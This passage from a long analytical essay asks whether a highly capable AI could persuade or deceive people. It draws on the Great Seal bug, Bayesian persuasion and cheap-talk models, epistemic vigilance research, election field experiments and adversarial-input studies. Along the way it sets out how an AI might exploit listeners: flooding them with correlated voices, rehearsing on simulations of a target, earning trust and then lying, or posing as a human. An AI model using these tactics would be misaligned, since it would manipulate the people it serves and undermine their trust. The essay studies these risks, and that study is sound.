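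This all fits the imagination claim. No one could have built the device in 1845, and in 1945 several people had most of the idea. American experts also understood it soon after they saw it. The FBI recognised from a visual examination that it was probably a resonant cavity, and had two working copies within three months. Unlike the eleventh-century householder looking at a drawing of an air conditioner, the Americans already knew all the physics they needed to understand the device, although they had failed to think of this particular one.

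But knowing the physics did not protect them. They had radar and the patent, expected hidden microphones, and searched the building repeatedly, yet they did not find this one. The FBI acknowledged in its report that listening devices are hard to counter without knowing what kind they are. The imagination claim therefore seems right about where new methods come from, but this does little to help the target. If an AI invented only new combinations of familiar things, people might understand each one fully, but only afterwards.

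The case is weaker evidence about persuasion, because only the electronics were new. The part of the scheme that worked on people was a friendly gift with something hidden inside, which the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* calls a Trojan Horse. Turning an idea into a dependable tool also takes time. The CIA began trying to make its own versions in the 1950s, with help from a Dutch laboratory, but did not have a reliable and reproducible cavity device until 1965.

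### The fingerprint argument

Sceptics also think an AI's deceptions would fail because it is easier to make an imitation useful than to make it undetectable. Anyone can print play money that works in a board game, because it only has to be portable and reasonably durable. Counterfeiting real banknotes is much harder because each note has many other features, some of them accidental. The counterfeiter does not know which of these an inspector will check, and the inspector can always think of another. On this view, an AI pretending to be someone's mother might write a plausible message, but it would make small mistakes that could expose it.

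The argument depends on how closely people look. Suppose a forger gets each feature right 95% of the time. An inspector who checks three features will miss the forgery about 86% of the time, while one who checks a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time. Most people read email much more like the first inspector. Many deceptions also need to last only until the target hands over a password.

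The Great Seal device did have a fingerprint. It returned a radio signal whenever it was in use, and the wood in front of its membrane had tiny holes. These clues helped only if someone checked for the right one at the right moment, and the Soviet operators could remove the main clue, the radio signal, by switching off their beam. The fingerprint argument is a good reason to expect that someone will eventually uncover a long-running deception, but the deceiver may have what it wants by then.

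The argument is also hard to reconcile with the channel claim. A banknote has hundreds of features to check, but a short text message has only its words and whatever the recipient can tell about its origin. Restricting an AI to text therefore makes it less expressive but also makes its forgeries easier. The best defence is often to use a different channel, for example by ringing the mother on her usual number. And an AI that openly offers to pay for a job does not need to imitate anyone.

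### Untried combinations and new tools

People who expect an AI to be inventive can accept the imagination claim and still think it leaves enormous room for invention. With 100 known persuasion techniques, there are about 160,000 ways to choose three and about nine billion ways to use five in a particular order. Humans cannot have tried more than a tiny fraction of these sequences. Most would presumably be useless, just as most combinations of radio parts do nothing, but the Great Seal device shows that an occasional combination can be valuable.

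An AI also has tools that no past deceiver had. MIRI gives the example of software that can measure someone's heart rate through a webcam, from slight changes of colour in the face that a human observer cannot see. A persuader using it could notice that a remark had alarmed someone who was hiding it well. An AI could also read everything a person has published before speaking to them. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, points out that an AI can produce images, video and sound as well as words. If deceivers' ideas depend on the technology of their day, these tools should lead to new kinds of deception.

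A sufficiently capable system could build further tools. Cegłowski, despite his scepticism, illustrates this with evolution, which had no direct route from the cheetah to the motorcycle but produced humans, who built one. MIRI similarly describes how people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. The tools at hand therefore limit an inventor only until it can make new ones, and how long that takes depends on how easily it can test them.

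### Trials that the target can notice

Theremin worked on the device in a secret laboratory within the Soviet prison camp system, where he could have built dozens of faulty versions without any American finding out. Once the finished device was in place, its operators could tell whether it was working by listening for the ambassador. The hollow in the carving was much larger than the device needed, and the FBI thought it had probably held an earlier model. If so, the Soviets replaced that model with a better one while the Americans had the carving.

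Inventing a new way to influence people is harder because it has to be tested on people. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs to try two messages on about 200 people each to tell a 20% success rate from a 10% one, and on about 15,000 each to tell 11% from 10%. A popular chatbot could run either test. But testing all nine billion sequences of five techniques on 200 people each would take about 1.8 trillion trials, or more than 200 for everyone alive. An AI could test only a small fraction of them, and would need good judgement to choose which.

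The problem is worse when the target is rare. There are only about 200 heads of state, so an AI could not run even one such comparison to learn what makes them resign. It could practise on mayors and company directors, but what works on them might not work on a president. A large request can also take months to succeed or fail, and by then so much else has happened that it is hard to tell what caused the result. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspects for a similar reason that training AI in persuasion would involve a "pretty long" feedback loop.

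Failed trials can also put people on their guard. If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the persuader, the persuader has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts undetected, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The essay describes an argument with a friend who believed that society would push back in this way. The friend said that software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, whereas humans adapt to new exploits and even to strange events that nobody has explained. Within weeks of Bezjian finding the Great Seal device, American engineers had equipment for detecting others like it.

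The essay answers that dictators have taken over countries despite these obstacles, so a superintelligence could too. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also fail for years. It could back several ambitious humans at once and give more help to those who made progress. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that slow feedback makes an AI harmless. But backing a promising politician is a very old method, and it is attractive here because people have already tested it.

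An AI might make up for the shortage of trials by learning from other people's experience. MIRI imagines a doctor who sees 100,000 patients in a twenty-year career, about as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of roughly 50,000 years of practice. Records of sales calls and election campaigns could provide something similar for persuasion. These records would show how people respond to methods that persuaders have already tried, but would be much less informative about new ones.

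Another of the essay's commenters suggests simulating the target and trying arguments on the simulation until one works. Nobody outside the AI would see the failures, and the AI could run millions of trials in the time a human takes to answer one email. But the AI would have built its simulation from the target's ordinary behaviour, and might be badly wrong about their reaction to something extraordinary. A method that looked irresistible in simulation might work there only because the simulation was inaccurate. The AI would have to check it on real people, although a good simulation would greatly reduce the number of checks.

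The feedback claim is therefore stronger than the other two, but only in a limited form. The need for feedback gives little protection against an AI that uses familiar methods on large numbers of ordinary people, since each trial takes little effort and failures are easy to overlook. It is a serious obstacle to using a new method on a particular, important person who may be suspicious and whom the AI cannot approach twice. How long it remains an obstacle depends largely on whether AI systems learn to predict how someone will react to something nobody has ever said to them. If they do, they can do most of their testing in private, as Theremin did.

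## How far a rational listener can be moved

Even an AI that could predict every reaction would face a limit if its listener reasoned well enough. Economists have worked out where this limit lies for a perfectly rational listener. The best-known account, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), shows that a speaker can change the decision of someone who makes no mistakes and knows that the speaker is choosing the evidence for selfish reasons, but only up to a limit that does not depend on the speaker's intelligence.

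The listener starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives to a claim before she sees any evidence. After seeing some evidence, she uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to reach a new probability, her *posterior*. The speaker controls the evidence by choosing a *signal*, a procedure such as a blood test or a survey whose results have known probabilities if the claim is true and if it is false. The speaker can choose any procedure, however lopsided, but has to report the result honestly.

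### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. If she sees no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants.

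The prosecutor can do better by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, it works out like this:

| Result of investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convicts |
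| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquits |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She gets 70% of her verdicts right, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone, so she has not made a mistake. The prosecutor has designed the investigation so that all its benefits go to the prosecution. When the judge convicts, the evidence is only just strong enough to justify it, so even a little extra evidence of her own would help her.

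Salespeople can use the same technique. A car dealer who tells some customers that a car is wrong for them becomes more believable to the rest, ideally just enough that they buy it.

### Prior divided by threshold

The judge's posterior is 50% in 60 of the 100 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%, her prior. A rational listener's posteriors always average to her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so the speaker can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior.

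Let *p* be the listener's prior, *t* the threshold at which she acts, and *q* the chance that her posterior reaches *t* or higher. The general limit is that *q* cannot be more than *p*/*t*. Cases where her posterior reaches *t* contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average posterior, and the other cases contribute at least zero, because a probability cannot be negative. The average posterior equals *p*, so *q* × *t* cannot be more than *p*.

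For the judge, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which the prosecutor achieves. For a listener who thinks a claim is 1% likely to be true and acts only if she becomes at least 90% sure, it gives 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. Revealing the truth would convince her 1% of the time, so even perfect selection of evidence adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the claim is false, the speaker has about a one in 890 chance of convincing her.

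The derivation does not depend on who the speaker is. A superintelligence might find the best signal faster or invent a more informative test, but the bound already covers every possible signal, so a new method of presenting evidence would work no better on this listener than the best known one.

The bound is less reassuring when a listener will act on a low probability. A parent might run home on a 5% chance that the house is on fire. If the parent starts out thinking the chance is 1%, a speaker could get the parent to run up to 20% of the time. A speaker can also try many claims. If each of 100 unrelated claims has a 1.1% chance of convincing the listener, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. But a rational listener is well calibrated, so about nine in ten of the claims she believes at 90% will be true.

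The listener may not gain much, though. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the model to an AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and wants a human to guess "yes" as often as possible. When the AI chooses its best strategy, the human's expected score is at most a fixed multiple of what she would get without help. The possible gain is smaller when the answers are nearly independent.

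### What the listener has to get right

The bound holds if the listener has a correct prior, knows how the speaker chooses what to show, and updates perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) makes the second condition precise by assuming that the listener sees which signal the speaker has chosen before she sees its result. If any of these conditions fails, a clever speaker can exceed the bound.

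Suppose that only 10% of defendants are guilty, but the judge still thinks 30% are. The prosecutor's investigation will point to guilt for all 10 guilty defendants and about 39 of the 90 innocent ones, so the judge will convict 49 out of 100. If she had known the true rate, no investigation could have led her to convict more than 20. The bound still describes what she expects to happen, but her expectations are wrong. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* that when a speaker and listener start from different priors, the speaker can usually gain from providing some evidence, even if the listener's error already favours the speaker. Kamenica calls this result striking.

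An AI trying to persuade rational listeners would gain most by finding out what each one is wrong about. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2026), which mentions large language models as an example, constructs algorithms that learn a listener's beliefs through repeated interaction. The algorithms work even if the listener tries to mislead them, and over many rounds the speaker does almost as well on average as if it had known her beliefs from the start. But *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (Sorokin, 2026) shows that what a listener already knows restricts what further evidence can achieve, which can protect her. A judge who personally saw the defendant in another city at the time of the crime will not convict, whatever the prosecutor shows her.

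Now suppose the judge has the right prior but does not realise that the prosecutor is leaving out test results. The prosecutor runs ten tests on an innocent defendant. Each test is twice as likely to look incriminating for a guilty person as for an innocent one, and twice as likely to look clean for an innocent person as for a guilty one. Three tests look incriminating, and the prosecutor shows the judge only those. If she takes them at face value, her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 77%. If she saw all ten results, it would fall to under 3%.

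A more intelligent speaker would be better at choosing what to show. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a speaker who looks for a set of true facts that will push a listener's belief past a threshold. The listener does not correct for what the speaker omits. Each fact can change the significance of all the others, so the speaker may have to consider whole combinations, and 50 facts can be combined in about a million billion ways. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a good selection is easy to check but no known method always finds one quickly. This may explain why people accept a persuasive case they would never have put together themselves.

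In principle, this difficulty limits a superintelligence too. But Wojtowicz compares the problem to finding mathematical proofs, and in 2026 AI systems found several famous proofs without a fast method that works for every proof. Some cases are also easy for anyone, such as picking the three bad test results out of ten.

A listener who does not know what the speaker has left out can still protect herself by reasoning about what that might be. In the model in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the speaker runs experiments in private and chooses which results to disclose, and the listener does not know how many experiments the speaker could run. Under general conditions, the speaker does exactly as well as the prosecutor who must report everything, so secrecy gives the speaker no extra advantage over a rational listener, though it would over a naive one.

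Mistakes in updating can be even more damaging. Suppose the listener with a 1% prior and a 90% threshold sees a news report that always appears if the claim is true and half the time if it is false. Her belief should rise to about 2%. But if she sees ten copies of the report and treats them as independent, her belief rises to 91%. The report appears about half the time, so the speaker's success rate rises from 1.1% to about 50%. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a speaker with unlimited signals can make such a listener believe anything. An AI that could write in thousands of voices would be well placed to try this.

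Releasing evidence in stages never helps against a rational listener, but *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) finds that it often helps against one who updates wrongly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for finding the best signal to a large class of faulty updating rules. A speaker who knows which mistake a listener makes can therefore often calculate how to exploit it. Real people make all these mistakes to some extent, so the bound shows how much good reasoning could protect them, and an AI could probably exceed that bound in practice.

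The model also leaves out some things a superintelligence might do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Tadepalli, 2022) asked whether the model could help people learn safely from persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that a real AI might be able to make the listener do something other than Bayesian updating. A cognitive exploit would be an extreme example. Eric Neyman pointed out that the model requires a list of all possible states of the world in advance. If an AI raises a possibility the listener has never considered, she has no prior for it.

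### When nobody can check the message

The prosecutor has to report results honestly, but many speakers can say whatever they like. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs nothing and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a rational listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from hers.

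For example, a mechanic knows how much a customer should spend on a repair, while she knows only that every amount from £0 to £100 is equally likely. She wants to spend the right amount, but he wants her to spend £10 more than that. If she believed exact figures, he would add £10 to each one, so she cannot take them literally. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the job is small (under £30) or large. She then spends the middle of that range, £15 or £65. If the right amount is exactly £30, he wants her to spend £40, which is equally far from £15 and £65. He prefers £15 for smaller jobs and £65 for larger ones, so he has no reason to lie about which kind it is.

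Sobel and Crawford show that this pattern is general. The speaker reveals only which range the truth lies in, and can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. If the mechanic wanted an extra £25 or more, he would call every job large, so the customer would ignore him and spend £50. Similarly, a judge would learn nothing from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and can say anything, so she would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication gives a speaker a larger gain than the one in their model. So a speaker facing a rational listener never gains more by lying than by choosing honest evidence well.

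Greater intelligence would not make the mechanic's word more credible, but it might help him hide what he wants. A customer who wrongly thinks his interests match hers will believe his exact figures and overpay by £10 every time. This is a serious weakness if the speaker is an AI whose goals nobody knows.

### Discounting a skilled speaker

Listeners often face something between honest evidence and cheap talk. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report is sometimes genuine and sometimes says whatever a political leader wants, and the firm reading it cannot tell which. Similarly, suppose that in the courtroom a laboratory reports the truth unless the prosecutor has tampered with the result, when it always reports guilt. The judge should convict on reports of guilt as long as the prosecutor tampers with no more than three in seven results. Beyond that, she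 should ignore the reports and acquit everyone, which leaves the prosecutor with no convictions.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) makes a similar argument about skilled persuasion. In its example, Diane has a belief about whether an attack will happen tomorrow, and someone tells her something relevant. What she hears is the sum of a part that reflects the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and she cannot separate them. If the message impresses her, this could be because it is true or because the speaker is persuasive. The larger the persuasive part, the less she should change her mind.

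In a simple statistical version of this model, Diane should multiply the strength of the message by the share of its variation that comes from the truth. She should give it half weight if truth and persuasion vary equally, and a tenth if persuasion varies nine times as much. Only the unpredictable part of the persuasion lowers this weight, because she could subtract a constant exaggeration. A speaker known for extraordinary persuasiveness could therefore move her less.

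This defence works only if Diane knows she is dealing with a skilled persuader. An AI could pose as an ordinary person or ask one of her friends to pass the message on. Discounting also makes her slower to believe true warnings, which would help an AI trying to make her ignore one. Mulligan suggests that people may need to place less trust in any communication that is not face to face, which would itself be a considerable loss.

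### Persuasion by real benefit

These limits apply to changing what someone believes about a fixed question, and they may matter less to a speaker who can choose what to ask for. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to make sure it is in their interests, then show them true evidence of this. If 60% of an AI's offers are good for the listener, and she accepts only when she is at least 90% confident that an offer is good, the bound allows the AI to succeed at most two-thirds of the time. An AI that is better at finding good offers can raise that figure without exploiting any mistake in her reasoning.

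Binder compares the most powerful persuaders to market makers, who profit by arranging trades between other people. One example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal authority and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades, and he gained influence by persuading senators to exchange assignments so that they got committees they valued more. There are about 20,500 ways to swap two of those seats and about 2.7 million ways to rotate three. An AI could search far more of these possibilities than Johnson could, for far more people. Binder concludes that an AI could achieve at least as much as rational persuasion allows, which for a sufficiently intelligent AI is probably well above the human level.

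Kamenica and Gentzkow would call some of this incentives rather than persuasion, because their model doesn't let the speaker pay the listener or otherwise change her payoffs. The distinction matters less to someone worried about what an AI could get people to do. It takes far more skill to find a three-way trade that nobody else has noticed than to hand over a bribe.

The lower bound is high only where good deals exist. Johnson could offer senators better committees, but an AI may have nothing to offer a head of state or a guard that would make up for what it asks of them. The other person also has to believe that the AI will deliver. A commenter on the online post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* concluded from the experiment it describes that bribery and blackmail persuade people best, provided that they expect the persuader to follow through. An AI with a bank account can pay in advance,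 but an AI on a sealed computer can only make a promise with nothing to back it. Johnson also harassed and cajoled senators, so his career does not show that good deals alone are enough.

Persuasion of this kind can be dangerous even if nobody is deceived. Each person may benefit from their own deal with the AI yet wish it had less power overall. Anyone who refuses a deal loses its whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. Competition between AIs could help, since rivals might offer better terms and people could use an AI of their own to compare offers. Binder is unsure this would last, because a slightly more capable AI would find better trades and could use the proceeds to extend its lead.

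## Human resistance to influence and the search for ways around it

Real listeners make mistakes that an ideal reasoner would not, but they also have defences that economists' models leave out. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to influence and reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. He doesn't think these defences always work. He once gave twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet, but there turned out to be no such doctor.

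If Mercier is right, an AI could still influence people by satisfying their defences, or it could look for an input that bypasses them. The evidence for these two approaches is quite different.

### Open but vigilant

Mercier developed his view with six colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for judging how far to believe what others tell them. The paper compares this to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians rarely worry about collisions, but only because they loosely monitor the people around them and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

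One mechanism, which *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* calls plausibility checking, makes people more likely to reject a claim the more it conflicts with what they already believe. Other mechanisms check whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and cares about the listener's interests. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, it makes sense for people to favour their own beliefs, because their senses evolved to inform them reliably while other people have their own incentives. Trust and good arguments can overcome this caution. For example, people who get a trick logic question wrong usually change their minds quite easily once someone explains the answer, even if they had felt sure.

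A well-known experiment that seems to show that people believe too readily used statements they had no reason to care about. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Those he distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, so he concluded that people believe first and doubt later. The effect disappeared when other psychologists used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father".

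Mercier also thinks that attempts to bypass thought have a terrible record. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he discusses the 23 American prisoners in the Korean War who chose to go to China, which newspapers took as proof of brainwashing. They were about half a percent of some 4,400 captives, and Mercier suspects that none was a real convert. They had collaborated with their captors and feared a court martial at home. The CIA's own search for mind control also failed. The story that a cinema flashed subliminal "drink Coke" messages is false, and later experiments found that such messages don't meaningfully influence behaviour.

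Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's 2020 book agrees that people are less gullible than is often claimed, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The best deceptions are never detected. Mercier, for instance, found out that someone posing as a doctor had deceived him only because his money never came back. People are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, so their protection has to come mostly from what they already know and whom they trust.

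### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns provide some of the best evidence on resistance, because they spend heavily on persuasion and sometimes let researchers choose at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. The existing ones covered leaflets, letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, and television and online advertising in American elections. The average effects on voters' choices, in percentage points, were:

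| Contest and timing of contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

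Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign near a general election persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or, most optimistically, one in 175. Earlier contact seems to work at first, but the effect fades before anyone votes. They also see clear effects in primaries, though the confidence interval for the average effect there is wide and includes zero.

For their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. The canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter, then described the candidates' records on it. Nearly all of these experiments found no effect on election day, even though a person had adapted the message to each voter. Rival campaigns could not have cancelled out the effect, because they did not know which voters the researchers had picked. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters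 have already heard everything they care to remember, and that most of them decide by party label. Voters in primaries and ballot measures have no party label to rely on.

In one state, Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which groups of voters were persuadable. Kalla and Broockman reported in a summary for campaigners that targeting those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition. The approach worked only in some elections and needed a lot of money and expertise. An AI that could run such tests cheaply might gain more by choosing whom to talk to than by improving its arguments.

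Whatever the average effect, a few messages may work very well on the right people. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such messages in the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they showed random groups of Americans one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement, and then asked about the candidates. The study covered 34,000 people and 49 political advertisements. On average, a political advertisement shifted opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the shift in voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero.

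The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and inside and outside battleground states. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion. In the corrected figures, the largest favourable shift from any advertisement in any week was 0.43 points, some of which was probably due to chance.

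This is evidence against large gains from matching messages to broad groups, but the study did not test messages written for one person. Choosing better advertisements may also bring some gains. Their effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would gain nearly five points. Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that the advertisements were all equally effective, but Hewitt et al. (2024) found that experiments help campaigns identify the persuasive ones, which are hard to predict.

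Small effects also seem to be normal outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

All these studies measure what human campaigners achieve in a few seconds or minutes, mostly on a choice that people have already made. They are good evidence that an AI could not swing a presidential election with better leaflets, but much weaker evidence about an AI adviser that someone consults every day, or about a request unrelated to party loyalty. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more persuasive messages.

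### Has evolution used up the headroom?

Some sceptics argue that evolution has left little room for anyone to become more persuasive. People who could win allies and mates by talking presumably had more children, so natural selection has acted on persuasion for a very long time, but hardly at all on advanced mathematics. On this view, AI should far surpass humans at mathematics long before it does so at persuasion, and its listeners will have inherited defences against the tricks that worked on their ancestors.

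Mercier's version concerns the listener. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listening mostly harmed the listeners, they would evolve to stop listening. Even enemies can communicate when a signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or injured gazelle cannot do, so the dogs can sensibly give up the chase. By contrast, a human foetus has no honest way of showing how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more, its mother produces large amounts to resist, and the result is about the same as if neither had produced them.

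This explains well why people are not helplessly gullible, but it doesn't rule out a persuader better than the best humans. Evolution is limited to materials that organisms can readily make, and it tends to stop improving a trait once it is good enough. Falcons are excellent fliers, for example, but they are far slower than jets. A human persuader also has one body, a limited memory and a few decades to practise, and selection could not remove those limits. People also differ enormously in how persuasive they are, which we wouldn't expect if selection had pushed everyone close to a ceiling.

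The prediction about timing has not held up very well either. AI did become superhuman at parts of mathematics in 2026, but *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) also reports experiments in which AI systems were "reliably more persuasive than expert humans".

The argument also does not show that listeners' defences are near their limit. Mercier rejects the idea of an arms race in which liars and listeners kept improving to keep up with each other, and compares humans with omnivores instead. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves and needs little judgement about food, while a rat will try almost anything and so has to be careful. Similarly, chimpanzees mostly ignore pointing, and humans became able to learn from each other only as they got better at checking what others told them.

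If this is right, exhausting or confusing people should make them more stubborn, because they fall back on an older habit of ignoring what others tell them. This would work against an AI that tries to overwhelm its listeners. It would be less of a problem for one with good arguments and a reputation for being right, because the defences let those through.

### Defences shaped by human speakers

How well a defence works depends on who is speaking. Suppose a listener accepts 90% of the true claims he hears and 20% of the false ones. If nine claims in ten are true, then out of every 100 he will accept 81 true claims and two false ones. Now suppose half the claims are lies from a skilled deceiver, who gets 60% of them accepted, and the rest are true. The listener will then accept 45 true claims and 30 false ones. His descendants might evolve to be more careful, but that would take many generations.

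*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes a more specific version of this objection. It accepts Mercier's account of human communication, in which confidence is informative because confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. A chatbot can sound as fluent and confident without risking anything, because its training rewarded it for producing what people like. The article cites research in which people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more, and short conversations with it left them with more extreme views and more certain of them.

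Mercier agrees that people's minds evolved for a different environment, but thinks the mismatch is less harmful than it sounds. He says that although people are surrounded by cheap, tempting food, even most overweight people are only around 10% off their ideal calorie intake. He is not worried about AI persuasion, mainly because attention is scarce. He argues that there are already more articles on every subject than anyone will read, so another thousand would make no difference. He also says he knows little about language models.

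The point about attention applies to propaganda, but not to someone who opens a chatbot to ask for advice. A good reputation can also protect a deceiver. An assistant that had answered a thousand questions correctly would have earned its user's trust, and could then lie about an important one. Ordinary vigilance is poorly suited to catching this, because people decide whether to trust a source partly by how reliable it has been.

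*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how well people resist false claims from AI and from humans. Persuaders argued for answers that participants disagreed with, some true and some false. In participants' first conversations, AI persuaders succeeded 82% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones. In the final conversations, the figures were 81% and 78%, so true answers had almost no advantage. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones in their final conversations.

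This looks like a failure of vigilance towards AI in particular, but it could also be that participants were less sure of their answers to begin with, and people who are unsure are easier to persuade of anything. Participants in the final AI conversations began 47% confident in their own answers, on average, compared with 89% for those who faced a human.

People's vigilance can also adjust faster than humans evolve. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general. It is unclear whether the warning would help against a system that hides that it is an AI, or on topics where one side has much better arguments.

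### Inputs that bypass judgement

A cognitive exploit would bypass vigilance altogether. The argument that such exploits exist starts from the fact that every action follows from some state of the brain. If an AI could work out which state leads to an action and find words or sounds that produce that state, the person would act. Image-recognition programs have a similar weakness. Someone who knows a program's internal settings can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that no human would notice, and the program will label it a gibbon.

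Humans have at least one such weakness too. In December 1997 a flashing scene in a Pokémon cartoon sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers to hospital, many of them with seizures. Scepticism could not have protected them. But a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity, and breaking a system is far easier than making it do something complicated. To type a password, for example, a person's brain has to work properly and carry out many steps in the right order.

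Three experiments have used AI to search for subtler effects. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained an AI adversary to influence people playing simple games. They used records of human choices to build a model of how people play, then trained the adversary against this simulated player before testing it on real ones.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options to win rewards. Before each choice, the adversary decided which options would carry a reward, and it had to give both the same number overall. It still got players to choose its preferred option about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did this partly by placing the other option's rewards on turns when players were unlikely to choose it. In another game, players had to press a button for some symbols and not for others, and the adversary arranged the order so that they made about a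 quarter more mistakes. It also learned to increase its own earnings in a game of investment and trust.

The players were responding fairly sensibly to misleading experience, so the experiment was closer to a rigged fruit machine than to mind control. The adversary also controlled everything that happened in the game. Outside the laboratory, a persuader would have to compete with the other influences in a person's life, and the person would rarely be choosing between two buttons that meant nothing to them.

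The second experiment tested whether images altered to fool machines also affect people. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly at Google, took pictures such as a vase of flowers and made two altered copies of each, for example one that pushed a machine towards labelling it a cat and one that pushed it towards labelling it a truck. They asked people which copy looked more like a cat. Participants could look for as long as they liked, and both copies still obviously showed a vase. Participants picked the "cat" copy slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

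So machines and people share some sensitivity to patterns that people cannot consciously identify. This is perhaps the closest of the three to a real exploit, but it only slightly biased people's answers to an odd question, and nobody thought they saw a cat or acted as if they had.

A 2025 study by Morgan Talbot and colleagues used related methods to help people learn. The researchers chose training pictures using a model's predictions of their difficulty, and altered some to make the important features clearer. Learners who practised with these were 33 to 72% more accurate than others at later classifying unaltered pictures, including medical images. This is a large and useful effect on judgement, but it came from using many examples to teach real differences to people who had every reason to cooperate.

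The third experiment measured brain activity directly. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 sentences, and used the language model GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language network. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for ones predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses, and showed these to new participants. The sentences chosen to raise activity produced a response about 86% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and those chosen to suppress it produced a response about 98% weaker.

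These effects are large, and they appeared in people the model had not been trained on. But "Turin loves me not, nor will" raised activity mainly because it is strange and takes effort to understand, while "We were sitting on the couch" takes almost none. The network's activity reflects how hard someone works to read a sentence and has no direct connection with whether they believe it. A persuader would need to predict responses in the systems that govern decisions and then connect them to a particular act, which none of the three experiments attempted.

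### Hypnosis and dangerous requests

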